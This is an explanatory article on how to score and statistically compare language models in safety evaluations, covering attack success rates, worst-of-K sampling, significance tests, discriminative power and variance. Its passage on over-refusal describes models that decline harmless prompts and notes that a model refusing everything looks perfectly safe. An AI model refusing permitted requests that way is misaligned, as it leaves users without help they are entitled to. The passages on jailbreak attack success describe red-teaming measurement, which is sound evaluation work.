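# Which metrics best separate language models in safety comparisons

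## What does a safety metric measure?

A safety metric is a rule for scoring a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It turns the model's judged responses to a set of prompts (the text users send it) into a score, or two models' responses into a preference. Developers use safety metrics to check a new model against the old one, and researchers and government institutes use them to compare models from different companies.

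Evaluators usually report a safety result as one percentage per model. That percentage depends on which prompts they send, how many responses they sample, who judges the responses, and how they combine the verdicts. Changing any one of these choices can change how the same models rank.

### From one prompt to one score

An evaluator chooses a set of harmful prompts, perhaps a hundred, to represent the requests that a safe model should not fulfil. One might ask for help building a phishing website. Each prompt may go to the model as written or after an attack has reworded it to get past the model's refusals, but it counts as one request either way. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Comparison requires valid measurement* because the name "attack success rate" suggests a count of attacks, while the usual rate counts the goals that the attacks achieve.

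Most models pick each next word of an answer partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a set of instructions on the next. The evaluator therefore has to fix how many responses to sample and under what settings. Chouldechova and colleagues list several settings that matter, including the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), the maximum length of a response, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The same model can earn different scores at different temperatures.

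A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each response is unsafe. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses three automatic judges. The first, keyword matching, marks a response as unsafe if it contains no stock refusal phrases. The second, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, gives each response a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as unsafe. The third is a large language model that rates responses according to written instructions.

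A safety metric also depends on which text the judge sees and how the metric counts responses that are hard to classify. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the evaluation in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) covers only the final answer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, labels responses "disputed" when they are not clearly safe or unsafe, and excludes them from its unsafe-response rate. If 18 of 100 responses are unsafe and 10 are disputed, the rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%, compared with 18% if all responses are counted.

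An evaluator who samples several responses to each prompt must combine their verdicts into one value per prompt, then combine those values into one score for the model. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* describes this order for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists several rules for combining the verdicts within a prompt, including the mean, the majority verdict, the maximum and "at least k". The result also depends on how the responses are coded. If unsafe responses are coded as 1, the maximum fails a prompt when any response is unsafe, but if safe responses are coded as 1, it passes a prompt when any response is safe. Inspect averages the verdicts by default, while the evaluation program described in EleutherAI's *Scoring and Metrics* uses only the first.

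Scores are usually combined across prompts with a plain average, but when prompts fall into categories, that average doesn't show how the categories were weighted. Inspect can average over all prompts at once, or average within each category and then across categories. The second method gives a category with few prompts far more weight.

The table shows four sampled responses from each of three invented models to each of five harmful prompts. A response is marked 1 if the judge found it unsafe and 0 if the judge found it safe.

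| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | First response only | Mean of all four | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 1111 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 0100 | 0010 | 1000 | 0001 | 0100 | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| C | 0110 | 0111 | 0001 | 0000 | 0000 | 0% | 30% | 60% |

All nine percentages come from the same sixty verdicts. On first responses alone, C looks spotless. On the mean of all four, B is the safest. Under the worst-of-four rule B fails every prompt, and A, which had the highest rate in both other columns, comes out best. Nobody has made a mistake here. A fulfils two of the five requests every time and the other three never, while B produces an unsafe response to any of them if the user keeps asking. Which is safer depends on whether the worry is a single request or a patient attacker. (A majority rule would bring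 a further difficulty, because C's responses to the first prompt split two and two. Inspect's majority setting leaves such a prompt without a score.)

Two teams that both report an "attack success rate" may not have used the same metric, because a metric includes every step that produces the score. The same name can cover different judges and different ways of combining their verdicts. For this reason, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, records the method and mathematical definition behind each metric's name.

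### The main kinds of metric

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge finds the model's output unsafe. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, defines it as the number of successfully attacked prompts divided by the number of harmful prompts. That formula doesn't specify how to count repeated attempts. Sampling one response per prompt gives a one-shot rate. Sampling K responses and counting a prompt if any of them is unsafe gives a worst-of-K rate, which some papers call Top-1. *AgentAuditor* (2025) instead describes the attack success rate as a percentage of attempts. By that definition, model B scores 25%, compared with 100% under the worst-of-four rule.

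A worst-of-K rate depends heavily on K, the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p = 0.01, going from one try to 90 raises the chance of at least one success from 1% to about 60%. An evaluator can also require more than one success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a prompt only if it passes a stated number of repeated evaluations, so the rate can fall as that number grows.

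A refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. *AgentAuditor* notes that this is practical to measure because a refusal is often easier to recognise than a harm. But a model can also be safe by giving a harmless answer, so *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports refusals separately from unsafe responses.

Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model declines. A refusal rate on harmful prompts is hard to interpret without it, because a model that declines everything scores perfectly. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this argument about encoded prompts, since a test with only harmful content cannot distinguish a model that recognises the harm from one that refuses anything encoded. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research prompts, uses Youden's J, which is the rate of correct refusals minus the rate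 of wrongful ones, so a model that refuses every prompt scores zero. Developers now also report over-refusal alongside harmless responses to harmful requests, as Anthropic does in its July 2026 account of Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI does in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026) sorts each run of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) into one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal or indeterminate.

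Graded harm scores record how bad a response is. A widely used example is StrongREJECT, in which the judge notes whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the published score as

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

which runs from 0 to 1. A response with s = 3 and c = 4 scores 0.625. Liu and colleagues print a version without the rescaling, (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2, on which an empty but unrefused answer gets 1 instead of 0. A cut-off turns grades back into a failure rate. In Nguyen and colleagues' study a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 counts as a success for the attack, so a response with s = 3 and c = 3, at exactly 0.5, counts as safe.

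In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two models' responses to the same prompt and picks one. Many such picks can produce a ranking of the models. The Elo system updates each model's rating after every comparison, so the order of the comparisons affects the result. *MemeArena* (2025) therefore adds the Bradley-Terry method, which fits one strength per model to all the comparisons at once. In this method, the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths.

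The results of a safety comparison depend a good deal on what the judge is asked to decide. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians judge the same medical responses in two ways: choosing the better of two overall, and rating how harmless each was from −2 to +2, where −1 or lower counts as a failure. Which response is better and which is more harmless are separate questions. A pairwise win is also relative, so one response can win even when both are dangerous.

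### What a difference between two scores means

A score describes the prompts and responses used to compute it, but readers usually want to know how the model would handle harmful requests of that kind in general. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the observed rate as an estimate of the quantity being compared, which is the probability of an unsafe response to a request from a defined population under defined conditions.

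A significance test checks how easily luck could explain a difference between two models. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally safe. Statisticians call the difference significant if the p-value is below a level fixed in advance, often 5%. Under the worst-of-four rule, A fails 40% of the prompts and B fails 100%. Both fail prompts 1 and 2, and only B fails the other three. If the models were equally safe, each of those three failures would be equally likely to come from A or B, and all three would come from the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The gap of sixty percentage points is therefore not significant at the 5% level. No gap on five yes-or-no prompts could be significant at that level under this test, because even if one model failed all five and the other failed none, the p-value would be 6.25%.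 A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the models are equally safe, because there may be too few data to detect a difference.

A confidence interval puts a range around the score. If the whole evaluation were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. For yes-or-no verdicts, UK AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1 and works well for small samples. For A's two failures in five prompts, the interval runs from about 12% to 77%. With 200 failures in 500 prompts, the rate is still 40%, but the interval narrows to about 36% to 44%. If two models' intervals do not overlap, the difference is almost certainly significant. If they overlap a little, the difference may still be significant, and testing it directly is more reliable than comparing the intervals.

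Neither tool can fix a comparison of two different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A large enough trial could make the difference statistically significant, but not meaningful. Comparing one model's one-shot rate with another's worst-of-K rate has the same fault. Chouldechova and colleagues also imagine a safety criterion that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus", which is precise but unrelated to safety.

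### Scoring the metrics themselves

Evaluating safety metrics is a different task from evaluating models, and it needs its own evidence. An evaluator comparing models keeps the metric fixed and asks whether one model is safer than another. To compare metrics, the evaluator applies several of them to the same models and responses and asks which works best.

Three tests help show how well a safety metric separates models. Discriminative power is the share of model pairs whose difference under the metric is statistically significant at a stated level. A metric that shows no differences cannot help anyone choose between models. Stability is how consistently the metric gives the same result when evaluators redraw the prompts or responses. Without it, the result holds only for one particular sample. Sensitivity to change is how much the metric moves, relative to its noise, when a model's safety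 changes by a known amount. Developers need this sensitivity to detect the effect of a safeguard they have added.

A metric can separate models consistently without measuring safety. Response word count, for example, would probably separate most pairs of models, and do so again on fresh prompts. A metric can also separate two models because its judge errs more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

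Researchers often check whether two metrics, or two draws of prompts, agree by comparing how they rank the models. Kendall's tau measures this agreement in one number. It is the number of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. In the table, the first-response column ranks the models C, B, A from safest to least safe, and the mean ranks them B, C, A. One of the three pairs has switched, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Between the mean and the worst-of-four column, every pair has switched, so tau is −1. Tau does not depend on the size of the gaps, so a switch between models at 25% and 30% counts as much as one between models at 5% and 90%.

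This kind of order is a model ranking, with one place for each model in the comparison. In research on search engines, "ranking" instead means the ordered list of results that a single system returns for a single query. Measures for these lists give more credit for a relevant result near the top than for one further down. The best known is nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which discounts each result's relevance by its position, adds up the discounted values, and divides the sum by the highest possible total. A language model responds to a harmful prompt with text rather than a ranked list, and four sampled responses to that prompt have no order of merit until someone sorts them.

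## How is a metric's power to separate models measured?

The standard way to measure a metric's discriminative power comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, where researchers needed a basis for choosing among many ways to score a list of results. Tetsuya Sakai proposed the method in 2006. For each metric, the evaluator scores every system on every query, runs a significance test on every pair of systems, and reports the share of pairs whose difference is significant.

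In a safety comparison, models replace search systems and prompts replace queries. The procedure needs only a score for each model on each prompt, so it works even though the models produce no ranked list. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), for example, counts significantly different pairs among models that describe how a recorded voice sounds.

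Suppose six models each answer 200 prompts once, and one model's failures are unrelated to another's. Their one-shot failure rates are 4%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 24%. The table gives z for each of the 15 pairs of models, which is the gap between the two rates divided by its standard error (the typical size of the random error in the gap). Values above 1.96, shown in bold, are significant at the 5% level.

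| | 5% | 8% | 12% | 18% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.48 | 1.69 | **2.98** | **4.59** | **6.02** |
| 5% | | 1.22 | **2.53** | **4.16** | **5.60** |
| 8% | | | 1.34 | **3.01** | **4.47** |
| 12% | | | | 1.69 | **3.16** |
| 18% | | | | | 1.48 |

Nine of the 15 pairs are significant, so the metric's discriminative power is 60%. To compare it with another metric, such as a graded harm score, the evaluator would rescore the same responses with that metric and count the significant pairs again.

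The 60% depends on the models being compared as well as on the metric. Adding a seventh model that fails 90% of the prompts would create six more pairs, all significant, and raise the figure to 15 out of 21, or 71%. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on Metric Stability*, point out that weak search systems inflate the figure in this way, and that some researchers remove the worst quarter of systems before they start. Two metrics can be compared only on the same models and prompts, with the same significance test.

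The 5% cut-off also hides how close the other pairs came to significance. In *Metrics, Statistics, Tests*, a lecture on search evaluation, Sakai therefore sorts the p-values of all the pairs and plots them as a curve for each metric. A metric with a lower curve is more discriminative, whatever the cut-off.

### Testing one pair

When two models have answered the same prompts, the evaluator can test the differences between their scores on each prompt instead of comparing two overall rates. In the table of sixty verdicts, models A and B had unsafe rates of 40% and 25% when each prompt's score was the mean of its four responses. A's score minus B's on the five prompts is 0.75, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which averages 0.15.

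A randomisation test, also called a permutation test, calculates how often chance would produce an average that large. If there were no real difference between the models, each of the five differences could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Five differences allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. In 20 of them, the average is at least 0.15 from zero in either direction, so the p-value is 20/32, or 0.625. With more prompts, there are soon too many combinations to list, but a random sample of them is enough. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, uses this test to compare models on 24 scenarios.

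The paired bootstrap, which Sakai used in his original work, simulates repeats of the experiment. For A and B it runs as follows:

1. Subtract the average, 0.15, from each difference. This leaves 0.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, which average zero, as they should if the models are equally safe.
2. Draw five values at random from that list, putting each one back before drawing the next.
3. Divide the average of the five by its standard error.
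4. Repeat many times, and find the share of repeats in which this ratio is at least as far from zero as in the real data, where it is 0.61.

That share, about 0.65 here, is the p-value. The two tests usually agree about as closely as they do here. Sakai cites a comparison by Smucker, Allan and Carterette, who found little practical difference between the bootstrap, the randomisation test and the ordinary t-test in search experiments.

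### Correcting for many pairs

A 5% significance level means that two equally safe models will look different one time in twenty. With 15 pairs there are 15 chances of such a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. (Pairs that share a model are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.)

Tukey's honestly significant difference (HSD) test compares the gap between each pair of models with the largest gap that chance produces among all the models. Sakai describes a version that needs only a table of scores, with one row per prompt and one column per model. The evaluator randomly shuffles each prompt's scores among the models, averages each column, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. After perhaps a thousand rounds, the p-value for a pair is the share of rounds in which the recorded gap exceeded the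 actual gap between the pair's averages.

For the six models above, the gap has to exceed about nine percentage points. Seven pairs qualify, so discriminative power drops from 60% to 47%. The two pairs that lose significance are 4% against 12% and 5% against 12%. Tukey's test applies the same nine-point threshold to every pair, which is a drawback for safety work because the scores of models that rarely fail vary less than the others. Holm's correction, which *BioDisclose* applies to its ten model pairs, uses p-values. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of pairs, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. In the six-model example, eight pairs remain significant.

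Correcting for multiple comparisons can reduce the share of separated pairs by much more than that. Webber and colleagues used uncorrected t-tests on two sets of search systems, and average precision, a common search metric, separated 64% of the pairs in one set and 73% in the other. *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches* (2023) applied Tukey's test to what appear to be the same two sets, and average precision separated 541 of 1,830 pairs (30%) in one and 3,731 of 8,256 (45%) in the other. A reader who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the metric had got worse.

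Corrections for multiple comparisons matter most for claims about particular models. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

### Why rare failures are hard to separate

Most developers try to make unsafe responses rare, and rare failures give a significance test little to work with. Take the models at 5% and 8% in the example. On 200 prompts they failed 10 and 16 times. The standard error of the gap is

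√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.0246

so z is 0.03 / 0.0246, or about 1.2, and the p-value is about 0.22. One model fails 60% more often than the other, and the test can't rule out luck.

The evaluator could have foreseen this by calculating the power of the test, which is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size. If the true rates are 5% and 8%, then 200 prompts per model give a power of only about 23%. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two rates p₁ and p₂ and a 5% significance level, the number of independent prompts needed per model is

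n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 5% and 8% this gives about 1,050 prompts per model. The next table keeps one model 60% worse than the other and changes only how common failures are.

| True failure rates | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | about 36 |
| 5% and 8% | about 1,050 |
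| 0.5% and 0.8% | about 11,300 |

Random error does shrink as failures become rarer, but the gap shrinks faster, and the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Many published comparisons use a few hundred prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examined OpenAI's claim that its reasoning model o1 fulfilled fewer harmful requests than existing models and also refused fewer harmless ones. The public evidence came from one set of 250 prompts and another of 313. The paper estimated the scores of o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published chart and tested both differences, finding a p-value of about 0.004 for one and about 0.12 for the other. The public data could not support the claim, because it requires both improvements. The paper still accepts the claim because OpenAI had also tested on larger internal sets.

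### Using the same prompts for both models

The figure of 1,050 assumes that the two models' failures are unrelated. If both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, the evaluator needs fewer prompts, because all the random error in the difference between their failure rates comes from prompts on which exactly one model fails.

If two models have failure rates of 5% and 8% and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on about 0.4% of prompts (5% of 8%), and testing them on the same prompts won't reduce the number of prompts needed to tell them apart. That number falls to about 780 if both models fail on 2% of prompts, and to about 430 if both fail on 4%. If the other model fails on every prompt that the safer model fails on, about 250 are enough. An evaluator can estimate the overlap from a small pilot before running the full test.

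Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general version of this calculation that also covers graded scores and repeated responses:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K_A + σ²_B / K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the gap to detect, and K is the number of responses sampled from each model per prompt. ω² is the variance across prompts in the true difference between the models, which shrinks when the models tend to score high or low on the same prompts. Each σ² term is the average variance in one model's scores over repeated responses to the same prompt. In Miller's example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repeated responses do not vary, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a three-point gap under these conditions takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

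Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the σ² terms but not ω². In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further sampling could reduce it only to about 6.6 points. The formula applies when the metric averages the responses, but not to a worst-of-K rate, whose meaning changes as K grows. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make responses more consistent, because doing so changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between prompts.

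Both formulas assume independent prompts, but safety prompts often come in families, such as ten rewordings of one request, which give less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. The usual correction is to divide the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The result is the equivalent number of independent prompts.

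*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems written from templates. A score from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The estimate of ρ was 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. For coding tasks from the same software project, the estimate of ρ was 0.037. The value for safety prompts could be anywhere between these two, so an evaluator who reuses requests has to measure ρ. *BioDisclose* avoids the problem by averaging over all the prompts in a scenario and treating its 24 scenarios as the sample.

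### When there are only a few dozen prompts

The z-values and sample sizes above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, however the individual scores are distributed. The number of scores needed depends on that distribution, and it can be large for yes-or-no scores with few failures.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the normal approximation on simulated data with known true rates. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. These figures are averages over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the intervals are less reliable when the true rate is low. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance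 of passing all 100 prompts. The usual formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if it were certain that the model never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 3.7%.

For single models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, which is calculated by treating every failure rate as equally likely at first and then updating on the observed counts. For two models that answer the same small set of questions, only the Bayesian intervals were reliable in their simulations. The Bayesian method also gives the probability that one model is less safe than the other. If one model fails on 10 of 200 prompts and the other on 16, and the results are treated as separate samples, the probability that the second model is less safe is about 88%. That is probably more useful to someone choosing between the models than "not significant".

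Miller recommends standard errors from the central limit theorem and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. His advice is meant for tests with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Intervals that are too narrow can make chance differences between models look significant, so a metric under which failures are rare could appear to have more discriminative power than it does.

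### Ties, signal and noise

A simpler measure is the number of pairs of models that a metric leaves exactly tied. Two models with true failure rates of 1% and 2% will record the same number of failures on 100 prompts about 21% of the time. Metrics with finer-grained scores produce fewer ties.

A metric that produces no ties may still separate models poorly, since adding random decimals to its scores would eliminate every tie. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) reports both distinct values and significantly separated pairs for measures used to compare 31 automatic scoring methods for machine translation, which make 465 pairs. Kendall's tau gave the 31 methods only 14 distinct values and separated 196 pairs significantly. Two other measures each gave all 31 methods distinct values, but one separated 306 pairs and the other 412. Counting ties is a quick way to find a metric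 that is too coarse, but measuring how well a metric separates models also requires significance tests.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the spread between models with the random variation in a single model's score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the models' average score. The noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few saved versions from its training, divided by the average of those scores. For the six models above, the signal is (24 − 4) / 11.8, or about 1.7. If one model's rate averaged 12% over its last few versions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the noise would be 0.125 and the ratio about 13.6.

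Developers often train small models on different collections of text to decide which collection to use for a large one. Heineman and colleagues then tested whether the ratio predicts how often such decisions are correct. Using 25 collections, they counted how often the collection that produced the better of two small models also produced the better of two large ones. Across their benchmarks, the share of correct decisions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio but did not correlate with signal or noise alone.

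They also replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous score based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 and the share of correct decisions from 68% to 95%. Decisions improved on 90% of the benchmarks.

These benchmarks all test knowledge, mathematics or programming, so the correlation may not hold for safety. An evaluator comparing finished models from several companies also has no saved versions, and would have to estimate the noise by sampling more responses or drawing new prompts. The signal also depends only on the two most extreme models. A metric that separates one terrible model from five others with identical scores could have a high ratio, but discriminative power would show that it separates only five of the 15 pairs.

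Another option is to measure how many prompts a metric needs to separate two models. *Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) does this for 66 pairs of search systems. It draws 300 random subsets of queries at each of several sizes, from 25 to 2,000, and finds the size at which 80% of the subsets show a significant difference between the two systems in a pair. The metric's score is the median of these sizes over all pairs. This may be the most practical measure for a safety team, because the number of prompts directly affects the cost of an evaluation.

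### What makes a search metric discriminative

Search researchers have long compared metrics this way, and some have asked why certain metrics do better. Studies often found that nDCG, which scores a ranked list and gives less weight to results further down, was the most discriminative. To explain why, Webber and colleagues took the results of five trials from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, with between 58 and 129 systems in each. They tested every pair of systems with a paired t-test at the 5% level.

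The study compared nDCG with three other metrics. Precision at 10 is the share of relevant documents among the first ten results. Rank-biased precision assumes a reader who moves from each result to the next with a fixed probability p, so a higher p gives more weight to results further down. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the relevant documents. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each metric separated.

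| Metric | TREC 5 | TREC 8 | Web 2001 | Robust 2004 | Terabyte 2005 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 59.4 | 51.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.8 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 59.5 |
| Rank-biased precision, p = 0.95 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| Average precision to rank 1,000 | 63.8 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 68.0 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
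| nDCG to rank 1,000 | 69.3 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 76.2 | 70.4 |

nDCG came first in three trials and average precision in two. But both read 1,000 results deep, while precision at 10 stops after ten and rank-biased precision gives little weight to anything far down the list. Webber and colleagues therefore varied the depth of each metric on the TREC 8 systems. When every metric read 100 results, the most discriminative separated 71.6% of pairs and the least discriminative 67.6%, a difference of four points. The weakest was recall, the share of all relevant documents found, and cutting it from 100 results to ten cost it 7.3 points. Depth mattered more than the choice of metric.

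Depth also changed how the systems ranked. The ranking under nDCG at depth 10 had a Kendall's tau of 0.98 with the ranking under rank-biased precision at p = 0.8, but only 0.81 with the ranking under nDCG at depth 1,000. Evidence for nDCG at depth 1,000 therefore doesn't support nDCG at depth 10.

nDCG might also have done well because of how TREC collects its judgements. Assessors read only the top results from some of the systems, and the scoring treats every unread document as irrelevant. This can favour similar systems, because they bring each other's documents into the set that the assessors read, and a metric that covers results far down the list might favour them further. Webber and colleagues found only slight support for this explanation. When they scored 100 results per query using judgements from the top ten alone, the order of systems had a tau of 0.94 with the order under full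 judgements. However, a few of the best systems dropped, and these were unusual in having involved people in the search. The evidence that nDCG gains from dividing by the best possible total was inconclusive. Webber and colleagues concluded that nDCG has a real but slight advantage, and that most of its lead comes from covering more of the list.

Discriminative power also rose for no good reason in some of the experiments. When standard average precision was computed at a fixed depth, using judgements on fewer documents increased the share of system pairs that differed significantly, even though the metric had less information about the systems.

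Webber and colleagues give an extreme example of this problem, a metric that ranks systems by name. Suppose a safety metric gives the six models 1 to 6 points in alphabetical order, whatever they write. The difference between any two models is then the same on every prompt, so all 15 pairs differ significantly and discriminative power is 100%. Fresh prompts would give the same order. No real safety metric could match these results, even though this one contains no information about safety.

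Sakai's definition of a metric excludes such cases because a metric must depend only on the system's output and the reference judgements. A word count would still qualify, though, and Sakai accepts that discriminative power cannot show whether a metric measures what people want to know.

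## Does the verdict hold when prompts or responses are drawn again?

A significance test uses one set of data. An evaluator can also collect new data and check whether the models rank in the same order. New responses to the same prompts show how much the scores depend on randomness in the models' answers. New prompts from the same source show how much the scores depend on which requests were chosen. A different benchmark (a published test with its own prompts and scoring rules) shows whether the order holds for other requests, and often for another kind of safety. The judge has to stay the same throughout, because a new judge changes the metric.

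The hypothetical models A, B and C each gave four responses to each of five prompts. Counting the first response to every prompt as one run of the test, the second as another, and so on, gives the following unsafe rates.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

C had no failures in the first run and tied with A in the other three. A scored 40% in all four runs because it always fails the same two requests. New prompts could change that score a lot, even though new responses can't, so the repeated 40% doesn't show that the measurement is precise.

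### How much comes from the prompts and how much from the responses

Suppose that a model has some probability of giving an unsafe response to each prompt. The between-prompt variance measures how much those probabilities differ from one prompt to the next. The within-prompt variance measures how much the verdicts on a single prompt vary. For a prompt with probability p it is p(1 − p), averaged over all the prompts, and it is zero for a model like A that always or never fails. If the evaluator samples n prompts with K responses each and averages all the verdicts, the variance of the score is

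(between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance / K) / n

and the standard error is its square root. Miller's sample-size formula has the same structure, but applies to the difference between two models.

Take a model with a failure rate of 10%, a between-prompt variance of 0.06 and a within-prompt variance of 0.03. (For yes-or-no verdicts the two always add up to the overall rate times one minus the rate, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.)

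| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.021 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.018 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.015 |

Doubling the number of prompts reduces the standard error more than collecting ten times as many responses per prompt, and it requires a fifth as many responses in total. With 200 prompts, even unlimited responses per prompt would only bring the standard error down to 0.017.

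Rerunning the same 200 prompts would understate this uncertainty. The score would vary between reruns with a standard deviation of √(0.03 / 200), or 0.012, while its actual standard error is 0.021. Getting nearly the same score again is therefore not enough to show that the result is reliable, because reruns capture only a third of the variance.

The balance of within-prompt and between-prompt variance differs between models, so a pilot with several responses per prompt is useful for measuring it. To estimate the within-prompt variance from K responses per prompt, the evaluator calculates p(1 − p) for each prompt from the observed verdicts, averages the results, and multiplies by K / (K − 1) to correct for the small number of responses. The between-prompt variance is the variance of the prompts' average scores minus the within-prompt variance divided by K. For model C, this gives about 0.17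 within prompts and 0.06 between them, so sampling four responses per prompt rather than one cuts the variance of its score by more than half. Extra responses for model A would not be worth the money.

### Giving two models the same luck

A model picks each token (a word or part of a word) in its response by a random draw from its vocabulary. Two models normally get separate draws, so one may do better by chance. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving both models the same draws. The evaluator does this by running both with the same random seed, which requires no extra computation.

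Suppose a prompt allows only the answers "yes" and "no", and "yes" is unsafe. One model answers "yes" 30% of the time and the other 20%. Each answer is sampled by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. The first model answers "yes" if the number is below 0.3, and the second if it is below 0.2. If each model gets its own draw, their answers differ 38% of the time, and sometimes the less safe model gives the safe answer. If they share a draw, their answers differ only when the number falls between 0.2 and 0.3, and the first model always gives the unsafe one. The average difference is ten percentage points with either method, but sharing draws reduces the variance of the difference from 0.37 to 0.09, so the evaluator needs about a quarter as many responses to measure it equally well.

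In general, for a given prompt,

variance with separate draws = variance with shared draws + 2 × covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two models tend to fail on the same draws. Sharing saves samples only if it is positive. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that it is when every response is one of two single tokens, as in the example. When a model can choose any single token and only one is correct, their proof requires the two models to be sufficiently similar. They expect the method to work best for versions of one model, such as a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). In their experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, shared draws needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

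The savings could be smaller on safety prompts that call for long answers, because once two responses diverge, the same random draws apply to different sentences and the verdicts are probably less closely related. The method also assumes that both models have the same vocabulary and that the evaluator can control the random draws. It therefore suits a developer testing a new safeguard better than an outsider comparing two companies' products. It reduces only the variance from sampling responses, not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

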